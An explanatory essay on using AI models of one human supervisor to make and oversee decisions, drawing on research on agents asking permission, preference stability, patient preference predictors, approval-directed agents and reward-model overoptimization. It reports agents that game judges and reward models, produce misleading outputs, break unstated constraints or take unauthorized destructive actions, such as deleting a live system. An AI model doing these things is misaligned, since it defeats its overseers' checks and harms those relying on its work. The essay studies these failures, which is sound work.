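Suppose each waiting request costs the charity £2 a day, and the manager has a 50 percent chance of answering one question on any given day. If ten questions are already waiting and no more arrive, an eleventh adds £44 in expected delay costs, which raises the total cost of asking it from £20 to £64. The copy should then approve a request if the chance that she would approve it is above 93.6 percent, and refuse if that chance is below 32 percent. It would now refuse a request with a 30 percent chance of approval, which it would have sent to her in a quiet week.

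## What happens when people are asked?

Asking a person helps only if the system asks at the right moment and the person's answer is better than the system's guess. Current AI agents often act without asking, and people often answer a hard question differently when asked again a few days later.

### Whether agents ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios that test when agents check with their users. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 matched pairs, the two scenarios are meant to differ in only one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see the result. For example, an agent told to clean up a downloads folder can reasonably move a thumbnail to the trash, but permanently deleting it is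 a bigger step.

Three computer-science students labeled every scenario independently. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, and two of the three agreed on another 70. The majority chose "act" for 69 scenarios and "ask permission" for 71, so there is little to learn from the labels about the other two responses. Three students don't represent users in general, and Pochampally treats their labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

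Ten models then judged each scenario five times. Their agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgment. A simple rule that looked for certain words agreed with the students on 69.1 percent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high score can mislead. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement, 73.4 percent, but raising the stakes never changed how often it acted. A copy of the grants manager built on such a model could score well and still treat a £50,000 request like a £500 one.

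The models' answers also depended on how Pochampally put the question. Across five equivalent formats, the share of scenarios in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for the most consistent model and 52.5 for the least consistent.

The most important finding is that every model asked the user questions less often when carrying out tasks than it had chosen to ask permission when judging the same scenarios. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and always gave the model a way to ask the user a question. The rate of asking fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 40.0 percent to 6.7 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

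It isn't clear why the models asked less often in the second test, where they had to come up with their own action and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Some may have picked a safer action that needed no question, since they used the tool from the original scenario in only 60 to 84 percent of runs. The drop in questions therefore doesn't imply an equal rise in unauthorized actions. But a charity that tests its copy by asking "would you check with the manager here?" will probably overestimate how often the copy checks.

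Written rules helped a lot. When a stated policy settled the matter, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time. The charity should therefore write down when the copy must ask, such as for any request above £10,000, instead of leaving that to the model's judgment.

The form of the question also affects whether models act on the answer. Pochampally answered the models' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after simple requests for permission, but only a third of the time after questions about timing, presumably because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or on Friday?"

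### Gaps that agents don't notice

An agent is more likely to ask about a gap that stops its work than about one that doesn't. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the instructions for 48 computer tasks. They removed or made vague the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any removed from the instructions.

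| Missing from the instructions | Success, questions unanswered | Estimated success, questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents whose instructions left out constraints finished 77.5 percent of the tasks, slightly more than agents with full instructions, but broke a constraint every time they finished. The small estimated gain suggests they asked in only about one run in 20. The result shows that an agent's questions provide little protection against breaking a rule it never saw. If the trustees had a rule against funding political groups and nobody told the copy, it would have no reason to ask.

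The right-hand column is optimistic because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average under full instructions, which assumes that the user would supply everything missing. How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. When instructions were incomplete, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three.

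### The same question on another day

The rule for when to ask treats the principal's answer as correct. Studies of kidney allocation test that assumption by asking people the same question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions in two weeks, and some pairs appeared in every session.

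In the larger of two studies, 52 participants gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent on three controversial ones. By the formula for retest agreement, a person who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time will give two different answers to the same question about 24 percent of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by the weights Boerstler and colleagues had estimated for the participants. A message told participants which patient they were about to choose and let them go back, but they changed their answer less than 2 percent of the time.

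Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time. They also trained a model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted rules both shifted than for people who were steady on both. For the people who shifted, errors usually became more frequent as time passed after training.

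Some of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A model should learn from their early answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons.

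These participants were members of the public deciding imaginary cases, and a professional may be more consistent. Suppose the manager also gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time on close calls. If a copy could predict that usual answer with 90 percent accuracy, asking her once would be less reliable than using the prediction. Asking her on three separate days and taking the majority would identify her usual answer about 95 percent of the time, provided she didn't remember her earlier answers. If the copy's prediction had only a 60 percent chance of being right, asking her once would be a large improvement.

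### Answers formed in the act of answering

People's answers also depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72 percent of people chose a program that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain over a gamble. Only 22 percent chose the same program when it was described in terms of the 400 people who would die. The kidney researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients each time, so some apparent changes of mind may have been reactions to the layout.

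A question can also change the view it is meant to measure. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about the same kind of kidney decision, in which four participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents mattered. The paper also reports that some people wanted more information before they could commit to a judgment.

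In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) distinguish preferences that people can state in advance from those they construct when they see the options. A traveler can ask for a nonstop flight under $500, but someone looking for a dress for a friend's wedding may not know what she wants until she sees it. The manager could probably state a limit on grants to new groups. But she may have no preference between two theater projects until she reads both applications, so the copy should show her both before asking which she prefers.

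People sometimes say they want one thing and do another. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults, who often said that an agent could do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight or the final say. Yet most users of Claude Code have switched off at least some of its permission prompts. These are different people doing different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Park and colleagues' digital twins are better evidence, because adding people's interviews and survey answers didn't improve predictions of how they divided real money.

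### Cases, pairs, rules and open questions

A system can ask a person about one case, a pair of options, or a general rule, or ask them to explain their reasons in their own words. An answer about a single case settles that case but gives little information about the next one.

Pairs can reveal how the manager trades one fact against another. Suppose she must choose between a group that wants £6,000 and has one late report, and an otherwise identical group that has no late reports but wants more money. Under the scoring rule fitted earlier, a late report lowers a group's score by 10 points and each £1,000 requested lowers it by 3, so she should switch to the group with the late report once the other asks for more than about £9,300. If the copy starts with a range of £6,000 to £14,000 and halves it with each question, three questions will locate the switching point to within £1,000.

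That assumes she always answers consistently, but the later questions are close calls, and people are least consistent on those. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so the copy should repeat some questions.

Even 60 choices between pairs give only a rough picture of someone's judgment. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. Models fitted to an artificial participant who never departed from a fixed rule agreed on 89 percent. So roughly half the disagreement between models of the same person probably came from having too little data, and the rest from the person not following a fixed rule.

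A general rule covers many cases, and Pochampally found that models follow explicit rules well. But a mistake in the rule affects every one of those cases. People may also state a rule that they don't apply, like the manager who endorses equal treatment but marks down new groups. Before adopting a rule, the copy could show her a few past decisions that the rule would have reversed.

Open questions help find facts that nobody thought to put on the form. Interviews made Park and colleagues' digital twins more accurate, though longer ones didn't reliably help in the MIT study. These studies used different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the ways of asking. A sensible sequence would be an open question about what matters, then pairs to estimate the weights, then a test of the resulting rule on real cases.

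### When the person can't answer

Doctors face this problem with patients who have lost the capacity to decide. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In such cases a *surrogate*, usually a relative, decides. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen.

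Surrogates are often wrong about what patients would choose. Researchers usually test them by separately giving a patient and a surrogate the same hypothetical scenarios. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people. The surrogates' accuracy was 68 percent, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, which also reports that earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly improve it. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one small study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

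Even 68 percent may overstate surrogates' accuracy, because they can often match patients' choices by chance when most people want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about stroke treatment 76.5 percent of the time. But in one scenario, agreement reached 96 percent because nearly everyone chose the same drug. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the scenarios.

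Some of these errors arise because surrogates aren't trying to predict. One survey cited in the life-story study found that 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Their accuracy improved when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from a large survey of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that this would treat the woman as a typical person of her age and background, regardless of her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning a language model on her own emails, posts, health records, past treatment decisions, and any questionnaires she completed while well. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how sure she would be.

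Nobody had fully built and tested this personalized predictor by April 2026. The nearest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its best accuracy was 70.6 percent. All three of its models, including one that used only demographic data, predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. That is encouraging for prediction in general, but it doesn't show that a patient's emails would add anything, because the models learned from many people's survey answers. The 70.6 percent also needs to be compared with the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

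In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics, some of whom doubt that language models are accurate enough. Earp and colleagues cite the accuracy of Park and colleagues' digital twins, but much of that accuracy came from answers that most people share. (One of the paper's authors, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, according to a disclosure in Keswani and colleagues.)

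Another objection is that when the patient's record doesn't cover a question, the model will fall back on what most people say. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes the model. They can, but if the woman never wrote about illness or dependence, stronger fine-tuning doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Critics also say that people present themselves selectively on social media. The reply is that developers can use other sources, and that people also present themselves favorably when they fill in ordinary advance directives. Another complaint is that a language model can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues think that knowing whether she wants treatment is useful even without knowing why. The model could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which she said she would never want to live in a certain condition, and her family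 could judge its relevance.

The critics and defenders disagree most about how accurate the predictor must be. Earp and colleagues originally wrote that it only had to be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Their critics want a much larger advantage to justify the cost and the risks to privacy. The 2026 reply concedes that the case is strongest if the predictor is much more accurate, but adds that one only as accurate as surrogates would still help patients who have no surrogate and might relieve relatives of some of the burden. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests and wouldn't use a predictor.

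No test can fully establish whether a prediction about an incapacitated patient was right, because nobody can ask the patient. Researchers have to test predictors on people who can still answer, and those people may change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

If there is time, it is better to ask the person before they lose the ability to answer. The commentators Ballantyne and Style suggest that the predictor could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. As with a copy's suggestions, the person should enter their own answers on the form before seeing the draft. The charity could do the same with its manager before she retires.

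## Can a copy of one supervisor oversee other AI systems?

A copy of one supervisor can check far more AI output than the supervisor could read. The copy is most useful for first checks that the supervisor then audits. Its judgments are least trustworthy when they are the only target used to train other systems.

Suppose the charity now runs AI agents that write to applicants, schedule payments and draft reports, taking 2,000 actions a day in total. Reviewing each action for one minute would take the manager about 33 hours a day. A copy trained on her past verdicts could score every action and send her the 50 with the lowest scores. The charity could also train the agents on those scores, so that they do more of what the copy rates highly.

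### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in the 2010s under the name *approval-directed agents*. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that chooses the action its human operator would consider best upon reflection. The agent doesn't pursue an outcome of its own. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its supervisor thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

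Christiano expected an agent guided by its manager's ratings to make milder mistakes than one with a slightly wrong goal. If the manager rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, but it won't work hard toward something she never wanted. She can also approve of changes to the agent itself.

The method depends on how she rates actions. Suppose an agent is about to pay a £50,000 grant. There is a 1 percent chance that the bank details are fraudulent, and checking them costs £20. If she gives 1 to whichever action turns out better and 0 to the other, paying immediately has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent pays. If her ratings reflect the money at stake, paying immediately loses £500 on average and checking loses £20, so the agent checks.

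Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, argues that the agent needs a model of the supervisor. An agent that tries to earn a high rating from the real person later could do so by deceiving them. If the agent instead rates each plan using a model of the person as they are now, a plan to deceive them gets a low rating. Byrnes compares this to someone who admires an honest friend and so doesn't want to win the friend's respect with a lie. A human couldn't rate the plans directly, because an advanced system might consider billions of them. But the model may differ from the person and knows no more than the person does, and Byrnes has no solution to either problem.

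Others doubted that the distinction would hold up. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several of these doubts. One is that an agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted approval is still maximizing a score, and may have the usual problems of systems that do. According to Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky also disputed Christiano's claim that this kind of agent would be robust to errors.

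### Many copies of one person

Christiano also proposed using copies of one person to produce better judgment than that person has alone. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes an idealized version called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a hard question by asking copies of themselves sub-questions, and those copies can ask more copies further sub-questions, and so on.

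If each copy of the manager asks five sub-questions and the process stops after four levels of sub-questions, 781 copies work on one grant. At ten minutes each, they spend 130 hours in total. But if the final answer is right only if every copy is right, and each copy is right 99.9 percent of the time, the final answer will be right only 46 percent of the time. Copies that check each other would catch many random slips, but not a misconception that all 781 share.

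*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. The manager would answer a hard question with help from several copies of the current model. Developers would train a new model to give that answer directly, then repeat the process with the new model as her assistant.

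Byrnes considers amplification a dead end because he doesn't think it would produce very capable systems, but he thinks approval-direction is worth rescuing. Language model developers now routinely use learned evaluators. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model usually represents many people's preferences rather than one supervisor's considered judgment.

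### Is imitation safer than pursuing a goal?

The safety argument for imitation is that a good copy does only what the person might do. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this argument to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of anyone, and training pushes an imitator toward good imitation. Training a long-term planner instead rewards competence, whether or not a person would use the same methods. A system that pursues the manager's inferred goal is such a planner, so a small error in the goal could lead it to do things she would never consider.

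Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, objects that a close copy of a person could lack important limits on how that person plans. Predicting someone's decisions well probably means reproducing some of the planning behind them. The manager thinks a year or two ahead and stops when a plan is good enough. A model that plans without those limits might be simpler and fit her ordinary decisions almost as well. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and notes that small errors in imitation could be harmless.

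Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to fit all its data, and nobody in the data planned without limits, so an advanced learner should detect the difference between a planner with limits and one without. This argument is convincing where the log has many examples, but weaker for situations unlike any in the log, because there is no record of the manager's limits in them.

Other critics worry about how a very capable imitator would arrive at its predictions. Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan in order to predict someone doesn't carry the plan out. They also adapt an argument from Evan Hubinger and colleagues that part of the model could have a goal of its own and imitate well only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would contribute nothing to the predictions,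 so training would tend to replace it with something useful. They put less weight on this reply than on the others because it depends on how developers build future models.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, a copy that would never cause extinction could still approve a fraudulent grant. Their argument also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate, not to agents that the charity trains to earn a copy's approval.

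### Training against the copy

Training other systems to get high scores from a copy can make the copy's rare errors common. Suppose an agent writes several drafts of each report and submits the one the copy scores highest. One draft in 1,000 has a feature that makes the copy rate it far too highly. If the agent writes one draft per report, this affects only about one report in 1,000. If it writes 1,000 drafts per report, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the feature, and the agent will probably submit that draft.

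Random errors in the copy's judgments would do less damage than errors that all point the same way. If the copy's errors and the real differences in quality both follow bell curves with the same variance, half of any apparent improvement is real on average, and choosing from more drafts still gives better ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that language models judging code are too lenient toward tidy programs with hidden defects. An optimizer can exploit this leniency because it is consistent.

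The early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human supervisors and trained smaller models to copy its preferences. They then selected the best of n answers by the copy's score and checked the original's score. The true gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the system would ordinarily write. The constants α and β depend on the copy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than without selection. The copy's own score keeps rising, so it gives no warning.

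More data made the copies more robust, but copies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The manager's log has only 1,000 decisions, though newer models may need fewer examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

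gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Even with p = 1, the most favorable case, 1,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million support at most 5.4. Collecting a thousand times more verdicts from the manager would raise the maximum gain by only 38 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew roughly as the formula predicts, but the supervisor was again a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time.

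A judge that reasons before it answers doesn't remove the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), systems trained with such judges learned to produce misleading outputs that scored well with a stronger judge and on common benchmarks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems, using either a judge's approval or correct answers as the target. For the larger of two models, training on approval left accuracy flat, while training on correct answers raised it by about five points. The smaller model showed no clear gain from either.

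Developers often try to limit the damage by restricting how far the trained system can diverge from an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't rule them out. If it gives such an action a chance of 1 in 1,000, the trained system can always take that action and use only ln 1,000, or 6.9 units, of the permitted divergence. If the imitator then predicts more of the same, continuing adds almost no divergence.

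An experiment in a 2024 paper rewarded a language model, playing a teacher, when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a limit of 20 units per conversation on how far it could drift from the original teacher, the model learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. With a limit of 10, it moved partway toward silence. Another model rated the original teacher's conversations better 85 to 89 percent of the time. The harm was mild, and the underlying theory describes an idealized learner. In theory, the imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed to ask for help when its candidate models disagree would avoid the problem, but nobody had a practical version when the paper appeared.

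The charity should keep checking the copy's scores against the manager's own. She could rate 100 of the agents' outputs a month without seeing the copy's scores. If the copy's average rises from 70 to 85 while hers stays at 70, the agents are learning to exploit the copy's errors, and the charity should stop training and return to an earlier version of the agents.

### Judgment the person lacks

A copy of the manager can't reliably recognize a flaw that she would miss. Suppose an AI agent designs a community hall, and the manager has a 10 percent chance of noticing each structural fault. A copy that always gives her more likely verdict will miss every such fault, however many designs it reads. This limitation matters more as AI systems become better than their supervisors at the work under review.

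If she approves only what she understands, the charity loses much of the benefit of a more capable system. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing new technology and plans to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A model of today's supervisor can't evaluate that plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means.

Amplification was meant to close this gap by dividing a hard judgment into easier ones. The manager can check whether a builder's quote adds up and whether the hall has enough exits, but she can't necessarily tell from those answers whether the whole structure will stand. A reader of Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the AI system for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow. This might help, but it would also reward explanations that merely sound convincing to her, so the charity still needs an engineer to assess the hall.

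### Opinions without authority

The copy can predict that the manager would approve a payment, but that doesn't mean she has approved it. She can hear an appeal, admit a mistake and change the policy. If the trustees ask why a grant went wrong, she has to answer and may lose her job. The copy can't take responsibility for a decision in this way, even if it can generate an explanation.

A copy also keeps the opinions in its training data. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitating a person doesn't reproduce how that person keeps learning. Developers can retrain the copy, but then the change comes from their new data and training procedure. If the manager decides that the charity should no longer use her copy, the copy may still predict that she consents, because she consented when she made the log.

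The charity's trustees can delegate some decisions to a copy, such as those on grants below £500. The copy's authority comes from that delegation, not from its resemblance to the manager. The trustees should name a person who is responsible for the copy's decisions and can switch it off, and set a date when the permission expires.

For anything larger, UT Austin's course slides *Authorization boundaries* separate whether an agent may request an effect from whether a human accepted that exact effect. If the manager approves £3,000 for minibus repairs and the agent changes the amount or the recipient, her approval no longer applies.

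Someone who approves each step may not have approved the result. *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, in Tech Policy Press, describes how Amazon engineers authorized a tool to help with coding. The tool deleted and recreated a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage that nobody had authorized. A copy that scores one action at a time could approve every such step, so the charity should also have someone review the whole plan.

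### One supervisor, several, or written principles

The charity could base its oversight on the manager, on several people, or on written principles.

| Basis for oversight | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | A single standard, sensible answers to cases no rule foresaw, and one person to ask | Her quirks and gaps affect every verdict |
| Several supervisors | Individual quirks partly cancel, and disagreement reveals doubtful cases | Shared errors remain, and nobody may feel responsible |
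| Written principles | Applicants can read and challenge them, and trustees can change them openly | Someone must interpret them, and they miss unforeseen cases |

Using copies of several people makes each copy's errors harder to exploit, provided the copies make different errors. Suppose three copies each overrate one draft in 1,000, and the charity uses the lowest of their scores. If the errors are independent, only one draft in a billion gets too high a score, but if all three copies overrate the same drafts, the rate is still one in 1,000.

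A group can also lack a consistent view. Suppose three officers each approve a request only if the need is real and the group can deliver.

| | Is the need real? | Can the group deliver? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for approving the request, but a majority also votes to refuse it. The charity therefore has to decide whether to count votes on the reasons or on the decision, which is a problem a single supervisor avoids.

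Written principles can guide a copy instead of replacing it. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge that receives the written criteria along with each case, so its verdicts can adapt when the criteria change. If the trustees decide to treat new groups equally, they can change one sentence in the criteria, whereas a copy trained only on the manager's log would need many new decisions to unlearn her 5-point penalty. But "treat new groups equally" doesn't settle whether a group with no reports should score the same as one with four good reports, and the manager's decisions show how she would score them.

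The charity can combine the three. Written rules would send every large or irreversible action to a person, and a copy of the manager and a copy of a second officer would score the rest. If the copies disagreed on 3 percent of the 2,000 daily actions, the manager would have 60 to review, about an hour's work. She would also need to read a random sample of the actions they agreed on.
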